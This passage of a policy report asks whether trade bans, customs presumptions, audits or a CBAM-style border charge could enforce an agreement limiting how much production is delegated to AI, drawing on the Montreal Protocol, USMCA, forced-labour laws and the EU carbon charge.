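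DeSombre rejects the common claim that substitutes already existed, which would have made the treaty easy to accept. DuPont, the main American producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year an industry group said fully satisfactory alternatives would not appear in the foreseeable future. Many substitutes were likely to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies needed the guaranteed market a treaty would create. By 1988 DuPont and others were announcing competitively priced substitutes for some uses, including electronics. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* confirms that the treaty increased scientific research and innovation on alternatives.

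Substitutes therefore explain little about why countries signed in 1987, but they made joining much cheaper in the 1990s. This makes it harder to tell how much the bans mattered, because the countries most often said to have joined under trade pressure joined as compliance was getting cheaper anyway.

Industry had its own reasons to support the treaty. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, DuPont's CFC patents had expired and the chemicals no longer earned it large profits, but replacements might. American companies also expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same costs.

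### Smuggling

The bans, together with the treaty's wide membership, seem to have prevented producers from relocating to escape the treaty. The OECD found very few documented cases of this. Leakage from countries inside the treaty was a more serious problem.

By 1997 smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year, about half the European Union's recorded consumption in 1994. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20% of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market. Much of the supply probably came from Russia, a party that had missed its deadline to stop production. Developing-country parties could also still make CFCs legally.

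Demand for smuggled CFCs came mainly from American drivers with old air conditioners. The United States taxed CFCs to discourage their use, and by 1995 the rate for the most common types was $5.35 a pound. Converting a car to another coolant cost $200 to $800, so a garage that bought smuggled CFCs could undercut its competitors and still make as much as $2,000 on a canister.

Recycled CFCs remained legal, and customs officers could hardly tell them from new ones. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled or claimed that a shipment was only passing through to another country. The parties had given up on regulating finished products by how they were made, but they faced the same kind of rule for CFCs themselves, whose legality depended on where they had come from. In 1997 the parties agreed to license all imports and exports so that governments could compare their records.

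DeSombre expected smuggling to fade as old air conditioners wore out, and thought the faster phase-out had helped the ozone layer more than smuggling had harmed it.

### What carries over to AI

The goods in Article 4 have rough counterparts in an AI agreement. AI chips and access to models resemble the chemicals, because other firms need them to automate. Products with an AI model inside, such as self-driving cars, resemble the refrigerators in Annex D, because an inspector can at least confirm that the model is there. Most other goods and services from an automated firm resemble the electronics cleaned with CFCs.

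The expert panel's objection to banning those electronics only partly applies to an AI agreement. The panel weighed a high cost of detection against a small benefit, because each product had used so little of the chemical. Under an AI agreement, products made by AI but not containing it could be most of the problem, so the parties would have reason to spend much more on detection. The spending would help only if they had some way to trace the use of AI in production.

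The coalition could also announce a future ban before knowing whether it would work, a tactic that may have persuaded South Korea. But governments now know how the first such threat ended, so a state that expected large gains from automation might wait to see whether the coalition could enforce the ban.

Exempting outsiders that comply would suit an AI agreement, because some governments might accept its limits but refuse to sign it. Their compliance would be hard to prove, though. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes the ozone treaty's commitments as measurable. Governments could count tonnes of each chemical and weight them by the damage they do. No similar unit exists for how much decision-making a country has handed to AI.

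A state with its own chips and capable models would be in the position that China and India were in, and could also supply other non-parties. An AI coalition might need to bring in such states with money or other benefits before its bans put much pressure on anyone else. The coalition would probably have domestic support, since firms required to keep people in charge would want their foreign rivals to face the same rule, as American CFC producers did.

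The ten-year delay would be harder to copy. Developing countries used few CFCs when the treaty began, so their exemption did limited damage at first. A state that could automate freely for ten years might take a large share of the parties' markets. It would then have to hire people back into work that machines did more cheaply.

Compensation would also be far more expensive. The Multilateral Fund mostly helped factories switch to a different chemical or process, after which many of them cost no more to run. Keeping people in charge would cost extra every year. In the earlier example, the human-directed product costs 100 and the automated one 70. If the rival complied and kept selling 1,000 units a year at 70, a fund would have to pay it 30,000 a year, and more as AI improved.

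## Can goods made with unrestricted AI be identified?

Most manufacturers will soon use AI for some of their work, and an agreement that limits delegation would allow much of that use. Proof that AI helped make a product would therefore not justify barring the product. The coalition would have to show that the producer delegated more to AI than the agreement allows, which depends on what people at the factory still decided.

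Suppose the agreement requires a qualified engineer to approve each design and a human manager to control production. A factory in a non-party state makes aluminium suspension arms, which connect a car's wheels to its body, without either. Its AI system designs the arm, schedules and adjusts the machines, and rejects faulty pieces, while 12 technicians keep the equipment running. The factory sells the arm for $70, while a factory in a party state charges $100. A firm in a neighbouring country builds the cheaper arm into a suspension unit. A carmaker in another country fits the unit to a $30,000 car, which it exports to a party state.

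### Testing the product

Signs of AI are easiest to look for in text. A detector scores a document on features such as how predictable its wording is, and labels it as AI-made if the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that the detector labels as AI-made.

The best commercial AI-text detectors make very few mistakes on simple cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human-written texts published before 2022 and on texts written entirely by recent models. Neither detector made an error, although the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, given only 200 human-written texts.

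Producers who obeyed the agreement would often write documents partly with AI, and mixed authorship is much harder to judge. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran the same two detectors on essays from before the release of ChatGPT, so every flag was an error. Both detectors rarely labelled an essay as AI-written, but false positives were much more common when their labels for mixed authorship were also counted. For GPTZero, counting that label and accepting less confident verdicts raised its false-positive rate about tenfold.

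How a detector should be tuned also depends on what counts as a violation. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that detecting any AI involvement requires different tuning from detecting a high share of AI writing. False positives remained a major problem even for Pangram, a detector trained to avoid them. No current detector measures whether a person had real control over the result, which is what an agreement on delegation would regulate.

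The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of documents checked. In the admissions study, each applicant submitted several essays, so an applicant was more likely to be falsely flagged than any single essay was. If a parts supplier submits 50 human-written documents and the detector wrongly flags 1% of such documents, the chance of at least one false flag is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

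Deliberate tampering can make detectors flag more human text as AI-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, then made small changes to the human texts. Inserting invisible characters raised one detector's false-positive rate to 98% and another's to 62%. Swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets raised the rates of two others to about 70%. Misspellings made almost no difference, and two of the nine detectors never exceeded 7% under any of the changes. Inspectors could remove invisible characters before testing, but they would have to anticipate each new trick, including any a competitor might use to make an honest supplier fail.

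Detectors for images and code can likewise estimate at most whether a model produced a file. Watermarks and provenance records could provide firmer evidence. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI developer builds into a model's output and that software can recognise. A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file, listing the tools that created and changed it. Watermarks and records that survive can identify the model and perhaps the date. But a developer in a non-party state has little reason to add them, and copying or converting a file can often remove them, so their absence does not show whether a model produced the file. Even a complete record would show only that somebody opened the design under an engineer's account, which is weak evidence that an engineer examined it.

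An inspector examining the suspension arm doesn't have the design file, because the drawings stay at the factory. The arm's shape follows from the load it carries, the metal and the machine that cut it, so an engineer could have drawn the same one. An unusual shape might suggest that software designed it, but engineers have used optimisation programs for decades, so a rule based on appearance would catch lawful producers.

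Laboratories can sometimes tell where a material came from. US customs uses isotopic testing, which compares the chemical signature of a material such as cotton with samples from known places. Delegating a decision to AI leaves no such signature in the goods. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem in Decision V/17.

### Auditing the factory

An auditor at the factory could draw on several kinds of evidence.

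| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and staffing records | How many people worked there, in which jobs and for what pay | A plant with ordinary robots also has few workers, and a firm can pay people who decide nothing |
| Approval logs | Which account approved a decision, and how long after the system proposed it | The producer keeps the log, and software can fill it with plausible approvals |
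| Compute bills | Roughly how much AI the firm rented | They don't show what the AI did, and a firm that owns its chips has no bill |
| On-site checks | Whether staff can explain decisions and overrule the system | Managers can rehearse a visit, and inspectors need permission to enter |

Auditors can learn more from these records by comparing them. If a log shows that an engineer approved 300 design changes on a day when payroll records show she was on leave, the auditor has found a discrepancy to investigate. An honest factory could still fail, for example because its engineers settle designs in conversation and log the approvals later in one batch.

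The closest working precedent for measuring labour inside a product is a rule for cars in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. A car can move between the three countries duty-free only if it passes several tests, including one on wages. According to the US Trade Representative's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), at least 40% of a passenger car's value, or 45% of a truck's, must count towards the wage test. For a passenger car, at least 25 percentage points must come from parts or assembly work at North American plants that pay an average base wage of at least $16 an hour. The carmaker can earn up to 10 more points for its spending on research and IT wages, and 5 for having an engine, transmission or battery plant that pays the same wage.

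The rule measures a plant's average wage, which is a poor guide to how much of the work people do there. If the average wage is high enough, the full value of the plant's parts counts. A plant could replace nine-tenths of its production workers with machines, pay the rest $30 an hour, and still qualify. The research credit even rises with automation, because it equals research and IT wages divided by production wages. A carmaker that spends $50 million on research and IT wages and $1 billion on production wages earns 5 points. If automating half its production work cuts its production wages to $500 million, it earns 10.

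An AI agreement could copy the certificates and audits but would need to measure something other than wages, such as hours of human work or the share of important decisions that people made. It would also need a threshold. Under the 40% rule, more than half a car's value can come from plants that fail the wage test, so a $70 arm would not affect whether a $30,000 car qualifies.

The evidence on compliance is thin. Between December 2020 and December 2025, US officials checked 219 labour certificates for errors and omissions. By the end of 2025 they had completed only two full audits of the labour rule. Each audit covered several plants, and both carmakers passed. USTR reports that suppliers were still learning which records to keep. Importers failed 230 of 961 separate checks on the origin of parts and used vehicles. The reasons included missing documents and failure to reply, so some of the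 goods may have met the rules.

Old goods are a particular problem. Used cars must pass the same tests as new ones, but nobody kept the necessary records for cars built before July 2020. Parts that an honest factory made before an AI agreement began would also lack the records they needed.

Complying with all the car rules together added about $200 to the cost of producing a vehicle when manufacturers changed suppliers to meet them, according to the US International Trade Commission's *USMCA Automotive Rules of Origin* (2025). The wage test's share of that cost is unknown. The study also describes a heavy burden on parts makers, who have had to hire staff and build systems to track compliance. Many small suppliers have no trade specialists and struggle to get certificates from their own suppliers. The maker of the suspension arm would be in this part of the supply chain.

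Some carmakers chose to pay the duty instead, which is only 2.5% on passenger cars. The share of light vehicles from Canada and Mexico that entered the United States outside the USMCA rose from 2% in 2019 to 11% in 2023. Producers who save 30% by automating would probably pay a 2.5% duty too. A larger penalty seems to have encouraged parts importers to use the agreement. In 2025 the United States put a 25% tariff on imported car parts but spared those that met the USMCA rules, and the share of parts imports claiming the agreement's benefits rose from 62% to 71%. USTR credits the tariff, although a change in how statisticians record imports may explain some of the increase.

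Workers can supply evidence that is missing from documents. USMCA lets anyone petition the US government about a factory in Mexico that denies its workers their union rights. By the end of 2025, the United States had suspended the final customs processing of about $30 billion in automotive goods from 39 factories after finding credible evidence of violations. Under an AI agreement, engineers who had lost their jobs could file similar complaints. But a factory with 12 technicians has few potential witnesses, and further automation reduces that number.

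Mexico also agreed to this system, and a non-party state probably would not. Sidley's *EU Forced Labor Regulation Moves Toward Implementation* explains that the European Commission's guidelines do not treat ordinary workplace audits as credible where a government is involved in forced labour, because workers cannot speak freely and inspectors have limited access. A state that encouraged its firms to automate could obstruct auditors in the same way.

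### Presuming a violation from the place of origin

A customs service can avoid much of this work by making importers prove that their goods are lawful. The United States has done this for goods from Xinjiang, a region of western China, since it began enforcing the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in June 2022. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) presumes that anything produced wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, involved forced labour, and refuses it entry. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that an importer can overturn it with evidence. The list had 144 organisations in August 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *UFLPA Annual Strategy Update* (2025). Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) reports that the government added 43 more in August 2026.

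An importer can get a shipment released in two ways. It can show that the supply chain has no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, so the act doesn't apply. Or it can accept that the act applies and prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that nobody used forced labour. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) summarises what CBP expects. If CBP only suspects a connection, the importer has 30 days to respond with purchase orders, production and transport records, and documents from suppliers further down the chain. Sworn statements, untranslated papers and redacted records are unlikely to be enough. If the importer is trying to overturn the presumption, a gap in the evidence for one supplier can cause the whole request to fail.

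CBP now releases few of the shipments it detains. From October 2024 to April 2026, it detained 17,651 shipments and refused entry to 10,959 of them, or 62%, according to McAllister and colleagues. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) put the share released at about 6.5% for the year to September 2025. CBP released a much larger share in the early period. By December 2023, it had released about 2,700 of the roughly 6,000 shipments it had reviewed, according to Kharon's *CBP Releases Latest Figures on Forced Labor Enforcement*.

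The totals are less reliable than the refusal rates. Troutman Pepper Locke counted 7,325 stopped shipments in the year to September 2025 and just over 18,000 since 2022. These figures are hard to reconcile with the count of 17,651 in 19 months. CBP changed its public database in early 2026, so the older and newer counts may not be comparable. Lawyers also disagree about the trend. Covington reports a marked fall in detentions since January 2025, while McAllister and colleagues find the current year broadly in line with the last.

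A high refusal rate doesn't prove that most of the goods involved forced labour. CBP's figures don't separate importers who disproved forced labour from those who showed that the act didn't apply. The 17,651 shipments were worth $295 million, about $17,000 each. At that value, an innocent importer may find it cheaper to send the goods elsewhere than to pay for translations and lawyers.

Car parts have become a main target of enforcement. In January and February 2025, 96% of the 2,918 shipments that CBP inspected under the act came from the car and aerospace industry, which had received little scrutiny of this kind until autumn 2024 (Kharon, 2025).

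If the coalition adopted the same presumption for AI, a customs officer could stop the $30,000 car because of its $70 arm, without knowing how the factory designed the arm. The carmaker would have to obtain staffing records and approval logs from a supplier's supplier, which might refuse to share them or no longer have them. The presumption would also catch factories where engineers approved every design but kept poor records. It would be wrong about one factory in ten if 90% of the non-party's factories broke the limit, and about eight in ten if only 20% did.

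The US act applies to one region and a list of companies. A presumption against all goods from a non-party state would cover far more, but it might still miss many goods, because a non-party's AI system could remotely run a factory inside a party state. Another US law presumes forced labour in goods that North Korean citizens produce anywhere in the world. The coalition could similarly list AI systems known to run factories without human control and presume a violation wherever a producer used one. Officers would then need to find out which system the factory used, and the operator could rename the system.

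The coalition could also act against individual firms. US customs can detain a company's goods on reasonable suspicion of forced labour. In June 2026 it detained copper from a Serbian producer and clothing from two Jordanian factories, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026). This approach would penalise fewer honest exporters, but customs would need some evidence about each factory before acting.

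### The European alternative

The European Union will prohibit goods made with forced labour from 14 December 2027. The ban covers products of any origin and firms of any size, according to Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026). The main difference from the US act is that officials may ban a product only after a thorough investigation, a requirement explained in Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation*. The European Commission investigates suspected forced labour outside the EU. Officials can also widen a case to other products from the same supplier or area, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines* (2026).

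Under a similar rule for AI, both the honest factory next door and the factory with 12 technicians could keep exporting unless the coalition found enough evidence against them. Investigating one supplier might take months, and a heavily automated country could have thousands of suppliers. The EU ban also excludes services (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so an equivalent AI rule would block imports of the arm but let a customer buy its design online.

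Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs. Documentary Compliance* predicts that other countries will tend to follow the American emphasis on documents. Border officials have little time for each shipment, and they can compare invoices and supply-chain maps more consistently than they can judge a company's conduct. For AI, however, the conduct is what matters. Documents can show where a robotic arm was on a given day, but are much weaker evidence that a manager was free to reject the system's production plan. An AI-managed factory could also easily generate complete, consistent and false paperwork. A customs service that looks for gaps in the records might then clear the worst offender's goods and stop those from a small human-run workshop whose records are incomplete.

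### Rerouting and false origin

Exporters can try to escape a presumption based on origin by sending goods through another country, which traders call transshipment. This is legal in itself, but it becomes origin fraud when someone falsely declares that the goods come from the country they passed through. With the suspension arm, nobody has to make a false declaration, because the carmaker can truthfully say that it built the car in its own country.

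The US act covers such cases because it applies to goods made even partly in Xinjiang. CBP can detain a product from a second country if any of its materials have a link to the region, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* explains. CBP has looked well beyond direct imports from China. By December 2023, Vietnam was the origin of 34% of the shipments inspected under the act, the same share as China. These figures cover only inspected shipments, so they don't measure how many goods with Xinjiang materials passed without inspection.

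Mixing goods from different factories is a simple way to evade the rule. The firm that builds the suspension units could buy 100,000 arms from a human-run factory and 60,000 from the automated one, then use the first factory's certificates for all of them. Isotopic tests can help expose when cotton from different places has been mixed, but they cannot distinguish between two arms cut from the same alloy. An auditor would have to notice that the certificates covered more arms than the human-run factory had sold, which requires records from both companies, in countries that may not cooperate. A listed factory could also export through a newly registered company until the coalition discovered the connection.

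The coalition could ask the countries in between to keep the goods out themselves. The United States tried this with forced labour in July 2026. It put duties of 10% or 12.5% on imports from 60 economies, after finding that 54 had no effective ban on goods made with forced labour and six had failed to enforce theirs. These economies supply more than 99% of US imports, according to *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 US Trading Partners*. Those that had a ban or had promised one could qualify for the lower rate. This resembles jurisdictional certification, because officials judge the country and don't need to trace any product.

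Steptoe lists seven countries with new import bans following the US investigation, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Cambodia. The difference between the two rates is small, so these governments may have cared as much about their wider relations with Washington as about the rate. The duties began just as a 10% US tariff on the whole world expired, which suggests they were partly meant to replace it. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* notes that cars and car parts are exempt because they already face other duties.

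A new law doesn't guarantee that a country will stop many goods. If the carmaker's government adopted the coalition's ban, its customs service could intercept the arm before the carmaker built it into a car, which would cost the carmaker less than losing a finished car. Customs officers would still need reliable records from the factory that made the arm.

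## Could imports be taxed for the AI used to make them?

If customs officers cannot tell which goods to ban, the coalition could tax imports instead. An honest exporter taxed by mistake would lose some money but not necessarily the sale. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has charged importers since January 2026 for the carbon dioxide that factories emit in making certain goods. Like the use of AI, these emissions leave no trace in the product. CBAM is a useful model for a tax on AI because it has to deal with foreign factories, missing records and long supply chains.

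### How the carbon charge works

Heavy industry in the EU needs an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Firms get some allowances free and buy the rest. Under CBAM, importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making their goods, at the average auction price of allowances. The charge covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

A product's embedded emissions are the emissions released in making it. For steel, aluminium and hydrogen, the charge covers only direct emissions, while for cement and fertilisers it also covers emissions from the electricity the producer bought. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025) notes that counting only direct emissions may leave out up to 70% of the emissions from making aluminium.

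An importer can use the producer's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise it must use a default value, which the European Commission sets for each product and country. The Commission marks up most default values by 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to Fastmarkets' *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* (2025). The mark-up is meant to encourage importers to use actual figures, according to a Luxembourg government guide, environnement.public.lu's *CBAM certificates and price*. The default works much like a rebuttable presumption, except that an importer without evidence pays more instead of losing the goods.

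Importers can make two deductions. One is for any carbon price the producer has already paid in its own country. The other matches the free allowances that EU producers receive, and is a percentage of a benchmark based on the emissions of the most efficient 10% of European plants making the same product. According to the consultancy Greensutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*, the percentage is 97.5% in 2026, 95% in 2027, 51.5% in 2030 and 14% in 2033. This deduction ends in 2034, because EU producers will no longer receive free allowances for these goods.

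A 2025 amendment exempts importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, although the exemption doesn't apply to electricity or hydrogen.

In words, the charge is the weight of the goods, multiplied by the cost of their emissions after the free-allowance deduction, minus any carbon price paid abroad. In symbols:

**C = M × [(E − f × B) × P − K]**

M is the weight of the goods in tonnes, E the embedded emissions per tonne, B the benchmark, and f the share of the benchmark that importers may still deduct. P is the certificate price, and K is the carbon price already paid on each tonne of goods. The full calculation also multiplies the benchmark by a correction factor, which is 1 in 2026.

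### One shipment of steel

For example, 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil, a common form of sheet steel, from India would be worth about €430,000 at €430 a tonne. *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* (Steven, 2025) reports that an Italian buyer paid about that price for a much larger cargo in December 2025.

India's default value is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of this steel, according to Greensutra's *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets the benchmark for steel from a blast furnace at 1.370 tonnes. Certificates for the first quarter of 2026 cost €75.36. The right-hand column assumes that a verifier has confirmed emissions of 2 tonnes and that the mill qualifies for the same deduction.

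| Per tonne of steel | Default value | Verified emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions (E) | 4.28 × 1.10 = 4.708 t | 2.000 t |
| Deduction (f × B) | 0.975 × 1.370 = 1.336 t | 1.336 t |
| Emissions the importer pays for | 3.372 t | 0.664 t |
| Charge at €75.36 | €254.13 | €50.06 |
| Charge on 1,000 tonnes | €254,130 | €50,060 |
| Charge as a share of the steel's price | 59% | 12% |

*European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* (Smith, 2026) gives the same €254.13 for Indian coil and quotes a specialist who thinks using actual emissions figures could cut the cost about fivefold. The importer's bill therefore depends far more on whether it has acceptable proof of those emissions than on the certificate price, which was €75.28 in the second quarter, barely changed from the first.

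If the mill had already paid €20 per tonne of steel in Indian carbon tax, the verified charge would fall to about €30, and India's government would keep the €20.

The charge will grow as the free-allowance deduction shrinks. At the same certificate price, the charge on the verified steel would be about €151 a tonne in 2034. With the default value and its 30% mark-up, it would be about €419, nearly the price of the steel itself.

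### The first year

Importers have owed the charge since 1 January 2026, but they can't pay it until certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027. They must declare their 2026 emissions and surrender the certificates by 30 September 2027. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the penalty for a missing certificate is €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

The EU is already extending the charge to downstream products, meaning goods made from the covered materials. If it taxes imported steel but not imported steel products, manufacturers can escape the cost by moving the next stage of production abroad. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 downstream products from January 2028, though both sides still have to adopt the deal formally. The Commission had proposed about 180 products and Parliament 457, according to *EU widens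 CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026).

EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives three criteria that a product had to meet to join the list. Carbon had to account for at least 5% of its cost, imports had to make up at least 10% of the EU market, and its production had to emit at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The value of imports under the charge would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. Most of the new products are simple for manufactured goods, with steel and aluminium making up almost 80% of their content on average.

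Makers of cars, car parts and farm machinery wanted a slower extension for products with many components. They argued that suppliers often lack verified data, so importers would have to use default values that overstate the emissions. The deal also includes an emergency brake that would let the EU suspend the charge for up to one year in ten if import prices stayed 62% above their five-year average for six months (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*).

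Changes to the EU's carbon market may weaken the charge too. The climate group Sandbag objects that proposals from the Commission and from Parliament's lead negotiator would both increase free allowances (Neder, 2026, *EU ETS amendments*). If producers of covered goods received more free allowances, importers would need a larger deduction to be treated equally. A World Trade Organization panel is also considering Russia's complaint about the charge.

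### Effects so far

Because nobody has yet bought a certificate, most of the evidence on trade comes from prices and buyers' reactions. The default value for Chinese steel slab rose from 1.75 tonnes in an earlier draft to 3.167 in December 2025, which put the expected charge at about €144 a tonne. Market sources told Fastmarkets that this was "quite unmanageable", while Brazil, with a smaller increase, remained a workable supplier. An Italian buyer wondered how customs would clear large cargoes of Indian and Indonesian steel. These reactions show that defaults can change which suppliers look affordable, but they come from a few traders and don't measure any change in imports.

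There are also signs that the charge encourages carbon pricing abroad. Turkey, the second-largest exporter of covered goods to the EU by weight, has its own emissions trading system. In November 2026 the Commission explicitly included that system in its rules for deducting foreign carbon prices (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The deduction gives Turkey a strong reason to price carbon, since its government can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU, but this doesn't prove that Turkey acted because of the charge. *Europe Is Embracing Green Protectionism* (2026) cites an estimate that China's carbon pricing could reduce its losses from CBAM by 30 to 60%.

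Exporters can also cut their bills without cutting emissions, a practice called resource shuffling. Suppose a steel company has a recycling mill that emits 0.5 tonnes per tonne of steel and a blast furnace that emits 2 tonnes. It used to sell steel from both to the EU. Now it sells only recycled steel to the EU and the rest elsewhere. Its emissions haven't changed, but its EU customers pay less.

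The incentive to shuffle is small at first. The charge on the recycled steel is about €32 a tonne with the 2026 deductions, which include a benchmark of 0.072 tonnes for recycled steel. That is €18 less than the charge on the blast-furnace steel. In 2034, with no deductions, the difference would be €113. The December deal gives the Commission more power to act against harmful shuffling, but it is unclear how much shuffling has happened so far.

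Default values limit shuffling because every mill in a country gets the same figure, but this also removes a mill's reason to become cleaner. Verified figures restore that reason but let a company shuffle by sending its cleanest output to the EU. The coalition would face the same choice with an AI charge, since exporters could keep one human-directed production line for goods sold to the coalition.

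Poorer countries as a group export few of the covered goods to the EU, but the cost is high for some. Iron and steel made up 30.8% of Zambia's exports to the EU in 2021 and 14.9% of Zimbabwe's, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report. It also cites a South African estimate that the charge could affect 28,000 jobs and $2 billion of exports. Some countries with cheap renewable electricity could gain by attracting cleaner factories. But their producers would need verified data, and in July 2026 SMM's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* described a verification bottleneck for Asian stainless steel exporters.

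Critics also point out that rich countries have failed to deliver the climate finance they promised. The EU could answer part of this criticism by spending the revenue in the exporting countries. If it refunded each mill's charge, the mill would have no reason to cut emissions. Paying for meters, verifiers or cleaner furnaces would avoid that problem. In the Indian example, acceptable proof saves €204,000 on a single shipment, so a small amount spent on verification could save exporters a lot.

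### The same formula for AI

An AI charge could copy the structure of the carbon charge, but each term would need something that does not yet exist.

| Term in the carbon charge | AI counterpart | What the coalition would need |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | Work and decisions handed to AI, including those in the parts | A unit to add them up in |
| Default value | An assumed amount for each country and industry | Reliable surveys of foreign factories |
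| Free-allowance deduction | The delegation that the agreement permits | A limit expressed in the same unit |
| Certificate price | A tax or permit price at home | A domestic tax or permit market |
| Carbon price paid abroad | AI tax paid abroad | Proof that the producer paid it and got no refund |
| 50-tonne exemption | An exemption for small importers by value | A way to stop large importers splitting up |

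The deduction for free allowances shows how a charge can go wrong even with a good unit. Turning iron ore into metal with natural gas produces lower emissions than using a blast furnace, but higher emissions than recycling steel. If the Commission had applied the blast-furnace benchmark to metal made with gas, its importers would have owed nothing at first, while importers of cleaner recycled steel would have had to pay, so the Commission created a separate benchmark. An AI charge would need a benchmark for every product it covered, from insurance policies to machine parts, and officials would have to revise these benchmarks as ordinary production methods changed.

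A credit for AI tax paid abroad might lead a non-party to adopt the tax but not the agreement's limit. The non-party could tax its own firms' AI at the coalition's rate, keep the revenue and let the firms automate as much as before. The coalition's firms would face fairer competition at home, but the non-party's workers would still lose their role in production.

If the coalition copied the EU's 5% test, carmakers could also avoid much of the charge by fitting parts abroad. A $30 charge on the automated factory's $70 suspension arm is only 0.1% of the price of the $30,000 car, so the test would exclude the car unless it contained about 50 such parts. Covering the car would close this gap, but the carmaker would then need figures on AI use from every supplier, and European manufacturers say they cannot yet get such figures for carbon.

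### What to tax

The bill also depends on what the coalition decides to tax. The arm's costs might look like this:

| Per arm | Factory in a party state | Automated factory in a non-party state |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and energy | $45 | $45 |
| Machines and profit | $15 | $15 |
| Wages | $40 | $6 |
| AI services | $0 | $4 |
| Price | $100 | $70 |

Each factory makes 100,000 arms a year and pays its employees an average of $50,000. The party's factory therefore employs 80 people, and the non-party's employs 12.

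A 50% tax on AI spending would add $2 to the cost of each imported arm. A 50% tax on the $34 in wages saved would add $17. On a shipment of 10,000 arms worth $700,000, the importer would owe $20,000 under the first tax and $170,000 under the second.

The coalition could close the $30 price gap with a tax of about 88% on the wages saved or 750% on AI spending. But at the 750% rate, another factory that replaced the same workers with a system costing $8 an arm would owe $60, twice as much for the same loss of human work. And if the price of AI then fell by 90%, the first factory could sell its arm for even less, $66.40, but would owe only $3 in tax instead of $30.

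Computing is easier to measure than most alternatives because a data centre can record how many chips a customer used and for how long. In that respect, it is the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. But the same hour of computing might help 80 engineers check their work or replace most of them, and a more efficient model would reduce the tax without returning any work to people. A factory with its own chips could also under-report their use.

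A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, has similar problems. Models divide text in different ways, and one may use thousands of tokens on a decision that another makes with fifty. A tax on AI spending could at least be based on invoices, but a manufacturer in the same corporate group as its AI supplier could buy the service for almost nothing. A government outside the agreement could also lower the price with a subsidy.

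Wages saved come closer to what the agreement is meant to protect. To calculate them, officials would have to decide how many people the factory would have employed without AI. They could consult past payrolls for an old factory, but a new one may never have employed anyone in those jobs. Officials would also have to choose a wage. If workers in the non-party state earned $10,000 a year, replacing 68 of them would save only $6.80 an arm. Using the party's wages would keep the figure at $34, but would tax the importer on a saving the factory never made.

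The labour share of value can be calculated without guessing about the past. It is a firm's wages divided by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. It is 73% for the party's factory, with $40 of wages in $55 of value added, and 29% for the automated one. The numbers could come from a firm's accounts, but they don't distinguish AI from ordinary robots, so a tax on a low labour share would fall on machinery of every kind. A firm could also reduce the tax by paying the same employees more.

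For a charge meant only to offset a cost advantage, wages saved are probably the least bad basis, because they follow the size of that advantage. But officials would have to rely heavily on estimates. An AI charge would then resemble the carbon charge with default values for almost everyone, and a factory that reported honestly would have little chance of lowering its bill.

### Why carbon is easier

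A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from India or Germany. Emissions from different factories can also be added together, so an importer can combine the figures for a car's steel and aluminium. Mills can calculate much of what they emit from the fuel and materials they use, regardless of who was in charge.

Automation can't be added up in this way, because one automated decision to close a factory may matter more than ten thousand to reorder screws. The effect of a decision also depends on whether somebody can overrule it and how much control people have already lost elsewhere. A coalition could assign weights to different kinds of decision, but the weights would be political choices that non-parties would dispute.

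The shared unit also makes a carbon price work as an incentive, because a mill can pay less only by emitting less, or at least by reporting lower emissions to a verifier. But a factory can reduce its tax on computing by switching to a more efficient model, without changing its staffing.

### A domestic cost to mirror

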